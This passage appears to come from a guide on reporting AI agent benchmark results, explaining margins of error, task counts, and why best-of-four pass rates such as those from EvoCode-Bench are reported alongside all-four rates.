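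Readers can judge how precise each rate is from the number of runs behind it. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the pass rate at stage 1 and 11 points at stage 4, where only 51 runs remain. If the runs cover several tasks, the report should also give the number of tasks, because ten runs of one task are weaker evidence about other tasks than one run of each of ten tasks.

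Finally, evaluators must report how they combine repeated attempts. An agent that completes 41% of its runs will succeed at least once in four independent attempts 88% of the time, but in all four only 3% of the time. In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen and colleagues found that 46.7% of agent-task pairs passed round 1 in at least one of four attempts and 31.4% in all four. By round 3, the figures were 26.9% and 7.7%. Publishing only the best-of-four figure would hide how unreliable the agents had become.
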